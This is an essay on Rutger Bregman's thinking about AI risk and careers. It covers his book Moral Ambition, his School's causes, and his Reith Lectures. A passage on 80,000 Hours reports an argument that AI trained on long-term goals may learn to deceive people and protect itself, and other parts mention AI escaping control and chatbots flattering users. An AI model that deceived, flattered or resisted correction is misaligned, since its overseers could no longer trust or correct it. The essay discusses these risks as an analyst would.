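# Rutger Bregman on AI risk and careers in AI safety

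## Who Rutger Bregman is and how Moral Ambition says to choose a career

Rutger Bregman (born 1988) is a Dutch historian and journalist who writes popular books about social progress. *Utopia for Realists* (Dutch 2014, English 2017) argued for a universal basic income, a fifteen-hour working week and open borders. *Humankind* (Dutch 2019, English 2020) argued that most people are decent. In January 2019 he drew worldwide attention at the World Economic Forum in Davos by telling business and political leaders to pay their taxes instead of talking about philanthropy. *Moral Ambition* came out in Dutch in March 2024 and in English in May 2025. Alongside the book, Bregman co-founded the School for Moral Ambition, a non-profit that helps professionals move into work on large social problems.

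In late 2025 he also began to warn publicly about artificial intelligence. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. Many people enter the field because they think AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In November 2026 Bregman wrote that he had once thought such careers "a waste of talent", so each of his statements on the subject needs a date. *Moral Ambition* is the place to start because it explains how he thinks people should decide what to work on.

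### The argument of the book

Bregman wrote *Moral Ambition* out of impatience with his own career. He had spent a decade in what he calls the awareness business, publishing ideas and hoping others would carry them out. In September 2025, he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that after Davos, "you go viral, but then nothing much happened after that." He had also been studying the campaigners who ended the British slave trade, and had come to think that their skill at building organisations mattered at least as much as their ideas. Moral ambition is his name for the combination he found in them of an activist's idealism and an entrepreneur's drive, in a career devoted to a pressing problem.

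Bregman thinks most able graduates instead go into consultancy, finance and corporate law, which he called the "Bermuda triangle of talent" in a May 2025 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (Mounk (2025), in *Rutger Bregman on How to Live a Moral Life*). Many plan to stay a few years, or to give the money away later, and then never leave.

Bregman attributes this to culture, citing a long-running survey of American first-year students. In the late 1960s, some 80 to 90 per cent called a meaningful philosophy of life a very important goal, and about half said the same of making money. Today the figures are reversed. "It is culture. It can change," he told David Marchese of the New York Times that same month, in an interview excerpted in *How can elites live better lives?* (2025). The survey supports the claim that goals shift within a couple of generations, but it is much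 weaker support for the hope that a book and a school can shift them back.

Other figures in the book are less reliable. Bregman repeats an estimate that a corporate lawyer does about $30,000 of damage to society each year and a commercial banker more than $100,000. The software engineer Boris Smus agreed with the direction of the estimate but found the numbers "very fishy" because they must depend on so many assumptions (Smus, *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*).

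Bregman sorts working lives on a grid by idealism and ambition, and he focuses mostly on people who have one without the other. Those with ambition but no ideals are the consultants and bankers. He calls idealists without ambition "noble losers", meaning people who care more about the purity of their own position than about results for those they claim to help. He told Mounk that an animal in a factory farm gains nothing when someone wins a debate in the group chat. He counts his younger self among the noble losers, and his criticism of them is aimed mostly at the political left, where he places himself.

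Bregman takes his models for the remaining corner, where both qualities meet, from history, chiefly Thomas Clarkson. At 25, Clarkson won a Cambridge essay prize on whether one human being may own another, and afterwards he kept thinking that someone ought to act on the answer. He worked for abolition for 61 years, travelled 35,000 miles around Britain and had a breakdown at 33. Ten of the twelve founders of the British abolition society were entrepreneurs, and Bregman stresses their pragmatism. When they learned that about a fifth of the white sailors on slave voyages died, they took that fact to the prime minister, because Parliament cared more about British sailors than about enslaved Africans. In *On Moral Ambition with Rutger Bregman*, Bregman told Ashtari and McElhone in mid-2025 how the lawyer James Stephen proposed in 1806 to ban only the foreign slave trade, a patriotic measure in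 wartime. Few members of Parliament realised that most British slave ships sailed under foreign flags, and the law ended around three quarters of the British trade.

A later model is Ralph Nader, the American consumer lawyer whose young staff, by one historian's estimate, contributed to at least 25 federal laws. Bregman also uses research on Europeans who hid Jews during the Second World War. Psychologists looked for a heroic personality and didn't find one, but they did find that 96 per cent of the people who were asked to help said yes. Bregman concludes that doing good deeds makes people good, and treats the whole book as a way of asking readers to help. The figure probably supports his argument less strongly than he suggests, because resisters who risked their lives by asking must have chosen carefully whom they asked.

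### Three tests for a problem

Bregman advises readers who leave their jobs not to choose their next work by following their passion. In his view, enthusiasm comes later, with the work. Smus quotes, with some dismay, the instruction "Forget your passions. Abandon your pet causes." from a passage about a training programme for charity founders. Bregman compares this approach to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which the wizard Gandalf never asked Frodo what he cared about, but told him what needed doing.

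In *Moral Ambition*, Bregman (2025) writes that the problems worth a career are "sizeable", "often super-solvable" and "sorely overlooked". He judges size by how many people or animals suffer and how badly, and solvability by whether anyone knows what would help. He also considers how many people already work on a problem, since one more person makes less difference in a crowded field.

Climate change is the example Bregman most often works through in interviews. It is sizeable, because it threatens billions of people, and he thinks it is solvable, because the main technologies exist and now need to be spread. But it is less neglected every year. Millions of people now work on it, and clean electricity and electric cars attract a great deal of money, so a newcomer would add little in those areas. The same three tests can also be applied to each part of the problem. Food, mostly meat and dairy,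 causes about 20 per cent of emissions, and few people work on it, partly because most people like eating meat. Substitutes for animal protein exist but need investment and friendlier regulation. He therefore advises people worried about the climate to work on food.

None of this is original to Bregman. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. Effective altruists call the tests scale, tractability and neglectedness, and they often write them as three factors to multiply:

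good done per extra euro = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra euro)

The last factor is why neglect matters. A million euros adds 10 per cent to a field with ten million, but only 0.01 per cent to one with ten billion.

Bregman keeps the three questions but uses them as a checklist instead of multiplying the scores. Multiplication lets an enormous score on scale make up for a poor one on tractability, whereas a problem that nobody knows how to solve fails the checklist. Many effective altruists rank AI risk near the top by multiplying. They reason that extinction would be about as large a harm as there could be and the field is small, so even modest odds of helping are worth a career. Someone looking for "super-solvable" problems could ask the same three questions about the same facts and pass AI by. Bregman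 does not give this reason in any of the 2025 interviews, but it would account for part of the gap between his list of causes and the movement's.

Smus objects to the first test. He argues that truly overlooked problems almost never look sizeable at first, so people who insist on size will end up working on the same agreed issues as everyone else. The objection has some merit, but he conflates how large a problem is with how well anyone has measured it. Bregman still considers smoking neglected, even though the figure he uses is eight million deaths a year.

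Mounk raised a more basic worry, that people can be wrong about which causes are good. His grandparents were morally ambitious and devoted their lives to communism. In the 1960s and 1970s, some serious philosophers saw abolishing the age of consent as the next step in sexual liberation. Bregman agreed with much of this and said he had changed his own mind about liberalising drugs. His answer was to stick to fighting problems that hardly anyone defends. Malaria kills 600,000 people a year, and he has never met anyone in favour of it. When television producers invite him to debate factory farming, they can't find anyone to argue the other side. He said the real disagreements are about methods, where he recommends humility and quick feedback.

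That advice is sensible for malaria, but it favours harms that people can already see and count. It works less well where experts disagree about whether the danger is real and where feedback may come too late to use.

### How much the book says about AI

Judging by its reviews, *Moral Ambition* says very little about AI risk. In the passage where Bregman defines moral ambition, quoted in Commonweal's review, he lists the great challenges of the time as climate change, corruption, gross inequality and the next pandemic. The reviewer in Oxford Political Review's *‘Moral Ambition’ Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* (2025) found that most of the work he suggests concerns extreme poverty and living standards. Effective altruists who read the book noticed short pitches, of uneven depth, for their movement's main causes. AI is one of those causes, so the book may mention it. But the reviewers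 report no argument for a career in AI safety, including the two best placed to notice one, Smus and the investor Albert Wenger. Smus himself brings up frontier AI, as a hope for scientific discovery. Wenger, in *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman (Book Review)*, says that Bregman ends by setting moral ambition against humanity's power in the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity shapes the whole planet. That theme is close to existential risk, but it is not an argument about AI.

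Bregman did not omit this out of ignorance, since he had supplied a blurb, "A monumental event", for *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism. MacAskill argues in the book that protecting people in the far future is a moral priority, and the description on Daunt Books' page for it lists the rise of AI among the things to get right.

Bregman's way of looking for causes may explain this better. He asks what future historians will condemn in the present, and he borrows from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah six signs that a common practice is wrong. Three of them are that people have long known the arguments against the practice, avoid uncomfortable facts about it, and find it hard to justify to their children. Factory farming shows all of the signs. But they apply to wrongs that a society already commits, as the slave trade was, so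 they don't identify a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, however likely it is.

His interviews from the book's English launch fit this picture, with one partial exception. The summary of his conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris on 2 May 2025 (Harris (2025), in *Better Things & Better People*) lists existential risk among the topics, along with the idea that humanity is at a hinge of its history. When Mounk mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area, Bregman moved on to the treatment of animals and then to free will. With Ashtari and McElhone he discussed AI as automation, a theme of *Utopia for Realists*, and complained that chatbots flatter their users. In September 2025 he was still saying, on The Great Simplification, that the culture had grown too gloomy about technology. "Everything has become Black Mirror," he said, referring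 to the dystopian television series, though he was careful not to endorse Silicon Valley's optimism either.

Readers who came to the book later could easily get a different impression. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *Can AI Lead Us to the Good Life?* (November 2025) asks in its introduction whether building a technology that might save or destroy the world is a moral pursuit. It places such questions "at the heart of" *Moral Ambition*. This is the programme's interpretation, but Bregman himself took up the theme in his BBC Reith Lectures, telling an audience at Stanford University that a revolutionary technology was "threatening our very existence".

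### Effective altruism and the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried

Bregman took more from effective altruism than the three tests. He belongs to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and he has described watching his record of donations grow the way other people watch their shares. Speaking to Ashtari and McElhone in mid-2025, he praised effective altruists above all for their moral seriousness. He said he had met people at their conferences who had given a kidney to a stranger, while the critics of capitalism he met at left-wing conferences lived ordinary lives.

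He also accepts the movement's central claim about charity, that the best organisations do a hundred or a thousand times as much good as the average one. In his example, training one guide dog costs about $40,000, which could instead treat hundreds of people for trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. These multiples are at the high end of what effective altruists believe. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that the best interventions within a field are about ten times as effective as the average, perhaps as much as a hundred. Even at the lower figure, what a person works on can matter more than how hard they work.

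Bregman rejects earning to give, the idea that a person might do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating the salary. He told Ashtari and McElhone that a decade on Wall Street changes a person's friends and desires, so someone who went in meaning to give may no longer want to. He also thinks the movement became too fond of spreadsheets and appeals mainly to what he calls "radical nerds".

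Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn in order to give. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised his fortune to effective altruist causes, and went to prison for fraud after the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Bregman had promoted the movement in the Netherlands until then, but by mid-2023 he no longer fully endorsed it. In the book, he uses Bankman-Fried as a warning against earning to give and against the kind of utilitarianism that lets one calculation override everything else. In September 2025 he told The Great Simplification that effective altruism had received bad press "probably for good reasons", and named Bankman-Fried. In the same answer he credited the movement with teaching him to prioritise, and he has kept its method for choosing causes. A little later he called himself a pluralist who did not want a single metric, such as the number of lives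 saved, to rule his life.

He explains this division of labour with another story from abolitionism. The Quakers, a small Protestant sect, opposed slavery early but achieved little because most people found them odd. The campaign took off when the evangelicals, who were more mainstream and charismatic, joined it. Bregman compares effective altruists to the Quakers and wants to recruit people who can play the evangelicals' role. He is happy to take people motivated by excitement, status or good company as well as by altruism.

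Effective altruists mostly welcomed the book but complained that it used their ideas without enough credit. Bregman gives a whole chapter to a charity incubator that grew out of the movement, but he doesn't say where the three tests came from and gives 80,000 Hours barely a footnote. Jacobin's *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (2025), written from outside the movement, notes that Todd had made a similar plea in a 2016 book. Some members defended Bregman's distance from effective altruism, arguing that a new movement would reach more people without the damaged name. Others were glad of an alternative because they felt that effective altruism had turned towards AI and the far future and away from ordinary charity, and they hoped Bregman would put charity back at the centre.

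A sharper reply was that if the best charities are ten to a hundred times as effective as the average, someone in an average charity job who gives a tenth of their salary to the best ones does between one and ten times as much good through the gift as through the work. By that reasoning, a banker who donates may well do more good than one who quits to work at an average non-profit. One person in animal advocacy added that good openings are scarce, and that several people had asked for advice after they had already resigned. Bregman's worry about what banking does to the banker still stands, but the arithmetic makes it hard to recommend quitting without a particular job in mind.

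### What reviewers objected to

Reviewers generally liked the book's energy, and The Irish Times' *Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman* (2025) found that its positivity outweighed its unwieldiness. The most serious objection was political. Jacobin accused Bregman of distrusting systemic change and called the result a shallow exercise in self-help. According to Oxford Political Review, he slips from saying that individuals have power to saying that only individuals do, and writes as though government did not exist.

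That last charge is overstated. Clarkson and Stephen wanted acts of Parliament, and the lessons Bregman draws from Nader include advice on lobbying congressional staff. The book therefore does discuss government, but as something for outsiders to put pressure on. Wenger complains more precisely that Bregman treats non-profits as the main vehicle for moral ambition and overlooks both start-ups and the option of going into politics or government oneself. Wenger and Smus both add that the legal tools Nader's movement created now also delay useful building projects, which Smus says include solar farms. The NZ Herald's reviewer granted that a reader might say Bregman overstates the need for new non-profits when established charities need people too, but considered this a quibble. Bregman has since moved some way towards that view. He told Ashtari and McElhone that too many people start new charities,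 and the School places its recruits with existing organisations.

*Moral Ambition* draws the charge of elitism because its intended readers went to good universities and have careers worth leaving. Bregman gives nearly the same reply each time. He told Prospect's *Brief Encounter* that anyone can be morally ambitious, citing Rosa Parks, who was a seamstress, but that the gifted and wealthy have an extra duty to use their privilege, not just check it. He also told The Great Simplification that he talks about McKinsey consultants so much because he is angry with them. His mocking tone is deliberate too. When Marchese asked why he calls other people's careers boring, Bregman answered that it works quite well.

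A reviewer at the University of Notre Dame made a different criticism, that Bregman separates impact from virtue and meaning. The reviewer sees Clarkson and Nader as people with vocations, who did not find their causes by maximising anything. The historical record Bregman relies on supports this, since Clarkson began studying slavery to win an essay prize, without anyone first ranking the world's problems for him. Bregman could answer that Clarkson was lucky to be set that question, and that most able people never come across one so important.

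## The School for Moral Ambition and the place of AI in its work

Bregman founded the School for Moral Ambition to give other able people the push that Clarkson got from his essay prize. He had the idea in the summer of 2023. The School's *A movement of ambitious idealists* names four co-founders: the designer Harald Dunnink, the former banker Julia van Boven, the former consultant Jan-Willem van Putten and the entrepreneur Ruben Timmerman. The School opened in March 2024, when the Dutch edition of the book came out, as Jacobin noted. It is a non-profit foundation with staff in Amsterdam, Brussels and New York, and van Putten is its executive director.

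Bregman gives the School everything he earns from *Moral Ambition* and from paid talks about it. The School's *How we are funded* puts the total at about €1.75 million so far. Fifteen founding funders gave between €100,000 and €300,000 each, and later donors include the Gates Foundation, Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The School takes no money from governments or corporate sponsors.

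Longview and Coefficient Giving also fund AI safety, but there is no sign that they steered the School towards it. Open Philanthropy's grant record, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition*, shows that it gave €400,000 in May 2025 for the European food fellowship, as part of its work on farm animal welfare.

In *He built a brand criticizing billionaires. Are billionaires now bankrolling his work?*, the journalist Tim Schwab objected that Bregman now takes money from philanthropies associated with the people he criticised at Davos, and that the School makes the money hard to trace. The School names every donor of €30,000 or more but doesn't say how much each gave. The Gates Foundation's *The School for Moral Ambition* (2025) lists a $75,000 grant for ten months of general costs, which is small compared with the income from the book.

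### What the School offers

The School's largest programme by number of participants is a free course called Circles. Six to eight people meet for about eight sessions of two to three hours and use the three tests to choose a problem to work on. More than 1,400 people had joined by December 2025, according to the School for Moral Ambition's *Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far* (2025). The School had expected more of them to change careers straight away. It found that the pressure to commit fully overwhelmed people who were still exploring, so it rewrote the course to include smaller steps. The change partly answers the complaint that some of Bregman's readers quit their jobs before they have another to go to.

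The career fellowship is for people who are ready to leave their jobs. Fellows train for a month, mostly in advocacy and influencing policy, and then spend six months at a campaign group, think tank or public body, often in Brussels. The School for Moral Ambition's *Revolutionize your career* asks for at least five years' work experience, and preferably about ten, but no background in the cause. Typical recruits are lawyers, consultants, economists and marketers. The School's *Career Fellowships* lists the pay as €4,000 gross a month in Belgium, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere, such as $2,000 in Kenya. Fellows on the American food programme first have to raise $70,000, with the School's help. The School doesn't guarantee anyone a job at the end.

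A separate American programme pays third-year students $15,000 to spend ten weeks with an organisation in New York or Washington. Banks and consultancies recruit second-year students for the summer after their third year, and the School wanted to recruit on the same timetable to reach students first. The programme began at Harvard, where 121 students applied for twelve places. A Princeton student asked to bring it there and the School declined, but the student still signed up more than 120 others for a campus group. Bregman (2026) describes these events in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video* and announces new fellowships at Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford.

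Founding to Give is harder to reconcile with the book. Ambitious Impact (AIM), the charity incubator Bregman devotes a chapter to, runs the programme, and the School helps find applicants. Participants receive a three-month stipend, look for co-founders and start technology companies, which need not do any good in themselves. In return, according to the School for Moral Ambition's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they pledge that when they sell the company, they will give effective charities at least half of whatever they personally make above $900,000. A founder who made $2.9 million would give at least $1 million.

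The School says it emphasised donations because high-impact projects were short of money in its first year. But this approach is very close to earning to give, which Bregman rejects because he thinks well-paid work changes people. Making the pledge at the start partly addresses that worry, but the founder may still spend years building a company before any charity benefits.

### Where fellows went afterwards

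By November 2026 the School had placed 92 fellows, and it has published the most about the first group. Prospect reported 24 fellows in that group, but the School's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships* counts 22. They started on 1 September 2024, and the School advertised their placements as running until 1 April 2025. In December 2025, 16 of the 22 were still active in tobacco control or food.

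One fellow, Erin Roman, became director of the Smoke Free Partnership, which campaigns for tobacco control in Europe. Joachim Verheyen testified before Moldova's parliament, which later passed stricter tobacco laws. He then founded a campaign group, Impact Unfiltered, with another fellow. Katrien Martens and Marin Vandamme built coalitions for a more sustainable mix of proteins from plants, animals and new sources, and their work grew into The Protein Project. A second European group graduated in March 2026. According to the School for Moral Ambition's *Fellowship Summit 2026*, its fellows had opposed restrictive labelling rules for veggie burgers and exposed funding gaps in tobacco control.

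Sixteen out of 22 is a good result for people who gave up established careers without the promise of a job, but some of them might have changed careers without the fellowship. More than 1,400 people applied in the first two years, and the School looked for fellows who were both capable and eager to leave their careers. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show how much difference the fellowship made, but the School's summary of its results doesn't include one.

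The effect of the fellows' work is even harder to determine. Moldova might have passed its law without Verheyen. Hosts rated their fellows 9.4 out of 10, but they were rating staff whom the School had recruited and helped pay for. Impact Unfiltered and The Protein Project are now on the School's list of hosts, so some former fellows have stayed in a field that the School is enlarging. All the outcomes the School reports from these fellowships are in food and tobacco, so they provide no direct evidence about careers in AI safety.

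### How AI joined the list of causes

The School for Moral Ambition chooses causes for its fellowships by asking where "talented generalists" can do the most good (*The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained*) and applying Bregman's three tests. In 2024 it chose tobacco and food. Tobacco met the tests because it kills an enormous number of people, countries with strong controls have cut smoking dramatically, and the organisations pressing for such controls are short of staff.

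In 2026 the School added American food policy and tax, working on tax with the economist Gabriel Zucman. That spring, van Putten argued in *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians* that in food, tobacco and tax alike, a few underfunded advocates face opponents with far more money. He did not mention AI as a cause to work on.

By then AI safety had appeared in the School's descriptions of its student programme. In December 2025 the School listed "safe and ethical AI" alongside climate change and inequality as problems for Harvard fellows. Its FAQ also lists "AI safety", and in September 2026 Bregman listed it after lead poisoning, child poverty and factory farming. None of these lists includes an argument for working on AI.

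The fellowship placements also show little sign of work on AI. The School for Moral Ambition's *University Fellowship* lists global health, legal aid, educational technology, reducing reoffending "and more" as areas where past fellows have worked. Its *U.S. University Fellowships* lists eleven hosts, including one called AI Plan, but doesn't explain what AI Plan does. None of the other ten is an AI safety organisation.

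The School for Moral Ambition probably added AI to its career programme between 21 September and 25 November 2026. On 21 September, a page about its global fellowships still listed only food, tobacco and tax. By 25 November, its main fellowship page had a fourth cause, "AI in Europe". The September page may have been out of date, in which case the School could have added AI earlier.

The School did not yet offer a fellowship for its new cause, AI. Its page still introduced the four causes as "the three we're starting with". The page linked to an explainer on AI in Europe, but the stipends, placements and joint European application described on the page were all for the older causes. Applications for the next round open in spring 2027, and the School did not say on the page whether AI would be one of the choices.

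### Is "AI in Europe" about safety?

In its short case for the cause, the School says that AI capabilities double every three months, that the US controls 74 per cent of the world's computing power while Europe holds less than 7 per cent, and that "whoever owns that power gets to write the rules". The first claim is imprecise because capabilities have no common unit. It probably refers to the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, which is what people usually mean when they talk about doubling.

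The second claim concerns compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, gives a similar figure, saying Europe hosts 5 per cent of global AI compute. But a count by location can understate how dependent Europe is, because it includes data centres that foreign companies control. For example, an American company's data centre in Ireland counts towards Europe's share, even though the company decides how to use it.

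The School's summary covers only Europe's dependence on foreign AI, not the risk of AI escaping human control. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues (2026) treat safety and dependence as separate problems. Europe, like everywhere else, faces AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and the possible loss of control over AI systems. Even if the world deals with those threats, they argue, the wealth and influence that AI creates will by default concentrate outside Europe. Europe would therefore still be dependent if American AI were perfectly safe, and having plenty of chips would not prevent it from building a system that nobody could control.

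The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million in 2026, argues that AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it. For example, countries other than the US and China could test models independently or verify that those two are keeping an agreement. This only works if those countries use their influence to make AI safer. Europe could instead use new data centres to join the race, adding another competitor with a reason to neglect safety.

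For now, "AI in Europe" is best understood as a concern about power and dependence, which fits Bregman's call in a June 2026 essay for Europe to build. The eventual placements could change that. The School's usual recruits could help a regulator test models for dangerous abilities, which would be AI safety work, or lobby for the faster data-centre permits that the Centre for Future Generations recommends, which would be industrial policy.

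### Why 80,000 Hours puts AI first

The careers charity 80,000 Hours applies nearly the same three tests but reaches a different answer. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the risks of advanced AI first, including loss of control and the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power. The charity still considers factory farming urgent. It began with global poverty in 2009, moved on to farm animals because so many suffer and so little money goes to helping them, and then began to consider people who haven't been born yet.

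Counting future people greatly affects the first test. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse. But if future people count too, and humanity could otherwise have lasted another 100 million years with one generation per century, the second war also prevents a million generations from existing. The School judges tobacco and factory farming by the harm they do now, and by that standard extinction gets no extra weight from the generations it would prevent.

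Someone who ignored future generations entirely could still put AI first if they thought it had a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction and that their work could reduce that risk. A 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, as many as tobacco causes in ten years.

Todd argues in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that once AI can do AI research, it will speed up its own improvement. He says experts in the technology put the chance that this argument is broadly right at 40 to 60 per cent. He also argues that people may lose control of the resulting systems. Developers can reward behaviour that looks good but can't directly reward good motives, and a system trained to pursue long-term goals may learn to protect itself and deceive people because both help it succeed. Both arguments are contested,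 and a reader who doubts either will put the risk from AI much lower.

The two organisations probably differ most on solvability. Governments already know how to reduce smoking, but nobody has yet shown how to control AI systems far more capable than people. An organisation can accept that weakness more easily if it multiplies the three scores than if it uses them as a checklist.

Neglectedness doesn't explain the gap, because AI safety also looks badly neglected, despite all the talk about AI. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and limiting the damage if they don't. For many other risks from AI, its estimate is in the tens.

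The School's preference for generalists may matter more. A month of training can prepare a lawyer to lobby on tobacco, but not to do machine-learning research. Yet AI policy also needs lawyers, economists and campaigners, and the European Union makes much of its policy in Brussels, where the School already places fellows. The preference therefore explains why the School would avoid technical research, but not why it took more than two years to add AI to its causes.

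## The 2025 Reith Lectures on technology and moral revolution

Bregman was warning about AI roughly a year before the School took it up, most prominently in the BBC's 2025 Reith Lectures. The BBC started this annual series of radio talks in 1948 with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Bregman chose as his intellectual hero when he was a student. But Bregman had never heard of the lectures when the BBC invited him, according to *Rutger Bregman on Fighting For Humanity In the Age of the Machine*, from Stanford's Corporations and Society Initiative.

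Bregman's four lectures share the title *Moral Revolution*, his term for a deep change in a society's moral standards that a small committed group sets off. In the first, he accuses Western elites of dishonesty and decadence. Much of the press coverage of that lecture was about a line on Donald Trump that the BBC cut. In the second, he uses the campaigns against slavery, for women's suffrage and for civil rights to argue that such groups have changed what societies find acceptable. In the last two, which both deal with technology, he applies that lesson to the present.

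### From automation to a new "realist utopia"

In the third lecture, "A Conspiracy of Decency", Bregman calls for a new "realist utopia" with fairer taxation and regulation of tech. The phrase recalls his book *Utopia for Realists*, in which he was much more optimistic about machines.

That book starts from the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction that within a century people would need to work only about fifteen hours a week. Working hours fell for decades, but the decline stalled in the 1980s. Bregman wanted to restart it and to introduce a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. His evidence included a 1970s experiment in the Canadian town of Dauphin, where a guaranteed income lifted families out of poverty and hospital admissions fell by 8.5 per cent. Dorling recounts in *Utopia for Realists and How We Can Get There, by Rutger Bregman* that Richard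 Nixon nearly introduced something similar across the United States, until a follower of the novelist Ayn Rand dissuaded him.

Automation made these ideas urgent. Bregman repeated an Oxford estimate that nearly half of American jobs could be automated within about twenty years, and he expected the gains to go to whoever owned the machines. He proposed sharing those gains through a basic income, a shorter working week and a shift of taxes from labour to capital, and he welcomed automation on those terms.

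In 2025 Bregman still supported redistribution and liked the idea of less work. In November he told the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast that the death of work might not be such a bad thing. But *Utopia for Realists* assumed that machines would do as they were told and considered only who would benefit. By the time of the lectures, he also wanted rules for the machines themselves. A basic income would not help against a system that its makers could not control, and it would do little about screens, which he says already take up people's free time.

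The third lecture compares the Fabian Society with the circle of free-market thinkers around Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman to show how a fringe programme can win. The Fabian Society was founded in 1884, and its members worked to bring socialism to Britain through research and gradual reform. In *Moral and Historical Confusion at the BBC*, Goldman replied that Bregman is wrong about the Fabians. Bregman calls the eight-hour day, votes for women and public education "utterly fringe" before the Fabians took them up, yet elementary schooling was compulsory by 1880 and some members of Parliament had tried to enfranchise women in 1867. Goldman also makes an error, saying that Tyneside engineers won the eight-hour day in 1871, when their strike was for a nine-hour day. Many Fabians were also keen eugenicists, and in 1935 two of their leaders, Sidney and Beatrice Webb, published an admiring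 book about Stalin's Soviet Union.

This is a more serious problem than the errors in dates. The Fabians were a small, committed and effective group, and some of what they wanted was appalling, so using the method Bregman recommends doesn't show that a cause is good. Goldman also complains that the Fabians meant to reform people from above, with or without their consent. Bregman does not want that for AI. In September 2025 he complained that "wonks" dominated the subject, and he called for a democratic process that involves the public.

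### The warning at Stanford

Bregman gave the fourth lecture, "Fighting for Humanity in the Age of the Machine", at Stanford's business school on 11 November 2025. He organised it around five questions that religions try to answer, and brought in AI at the third, "Where are we going?". The scientist Jared Diamond once called farming the worst mistake in human history, and Bregman said AI may be another such mistake.

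The comparison is a good one. Diamond argued that farming fed more people but gave them a worse diet, and that farmers then displaced hunter-gatherers by force of numbers. A technology can therefore spread because its users outcompete everyone else, even if most people end up worse off. Many people who worry about a race between AI companies fear something similar.

In *Tempering the power of the machine*, an extract from the lecture, Bregman describes companies racing to create "alien minds" that nobody understands and that people may be unable to control. He also discusses technology's effects on its users, citing falling literacy and numeracy, rising teenage depression, and a 70 per cent drop since 2003 in the time American teenagers spend at parties. He argues that social media captured people's attention and that AI will be used to seek their affection, through companions that tell users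 whatever they want to hear. He compares such relationships to junk food. He says people may lose control of themselves as well as their machines.

Nearly all the evidence in the extract is about the second danger, mostly phones and social media. The party figure doesn't establish that screens caused the decline, and it is irrelevant to whether a future AI system could escape human control. On that risk, Bregman relies on the statement that the companies don't understand what they are building. Plenty of AI researchers agree with him, but he offers a sceptical listener little argument.

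At Stanford, Bregman urged privileged people, including much of his audience, to do better in shaping the future. He makes the same demand in *Moral Ambition*, but the lecture added AI to the reasons for it. The published accounts of the lecture don't mention any advice to take up AI safety as a career. They focus on his prediction of a popular revolt and his warning to Silicon Valley that "you're awakening a dragon".

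### Temperance as a model

Bregman uses a dragon as a metaphor for public anger, and his precedent is the temperance movement, the nineteenth-century campaign against alcohol. Drinking was then a social catastrophe. Alcohol was sold with no age limits or warning labels, and drinkers spent their wages in taverns while their families suffered violence and neglect. Women and workers led the revolt. Bregman says they understood addiction as losing the power to choose, and they demanded higher taxes, stricter licensing and finally prohibition. He thinks apps and algorithms are the new addiction industry, and that AI will "supercharge" it.

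Bregman would probably not have chosen this example when he was younger. He told Mounk in May 2025 that a decade earlier he had believed prohibition would always fail. The cannabis shops he saw all over New York helped change his mind, because legalization had given companies a large commercial interest in making people addicted.

The most detailed response to the lecture came from the cultural researcher Elton (2026), who accepts the comparison but draws a different lesson. Bregman proposed "dopamine taxes" on advertising revenue, modelled on alcohol taxes. Elton doubts that governments will impose them, because they are counting on AI companies for economic growth. Britain's government is unlikely to act against YouTube because it has a partnership with Google's parent company.

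Elton would rather change social norms, as he says the British temperance movement did. In 1832 seven men in Preston signed a pledge to give up alcohol altogether. The Band of Hope, founded in 1847, asked children to take the pledge and had enrolled three million by 1897. British drinking peaked in 1876, and in 1931 a royal commission found that drunkenness had "gone out of fashion". Elton gives the law too little credit, though. During the First World War the government cut pub hours, raised duties and had brewers weaken their beer, and consumption fell steeply.

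American campaigners went further and won a constitutional ban, which Bregman cites as proof of their strength. He says less about how the ban ended. Prohibition took effect in 1920, bootleggers met much of the demand, and the country repealed it in 1933. Alcohol taxes had supplied around a third of federal revenue, and the government could afford to give them up only after it introduced an income tax in 1913. During the Depression, it wanted that revenue back. This supports Elton's point about dependence, since a government that sees AI as its main hope of growth will find it hard to restrain AI companies until it sees another source of growth.

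Public opinion is also harder to judge than Bregman suggests. He cites polls in which people favour more AI regulation by three to one, but he had told The Great Simplification about a Dutch study in which the people who felt guiltiest about flying often flew the most. Phone sales show a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Elton notes that British sales of basic Nokia handsets rose from 400,000 to 450,000 in 2024, in a country with 68 million smartphone users.

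Temperance is a fairly good model for dealing with the addictive side of AI. If enough parents in a class agree to withhold smartphones, their children can go without them and still keep their friends. But such a pledge wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous system that someone else builds. For that risk, it is better to target the few companies able to train the most advanced models. In that respect, AI may be easier to restrict than alcohol, which anyone can make at home.

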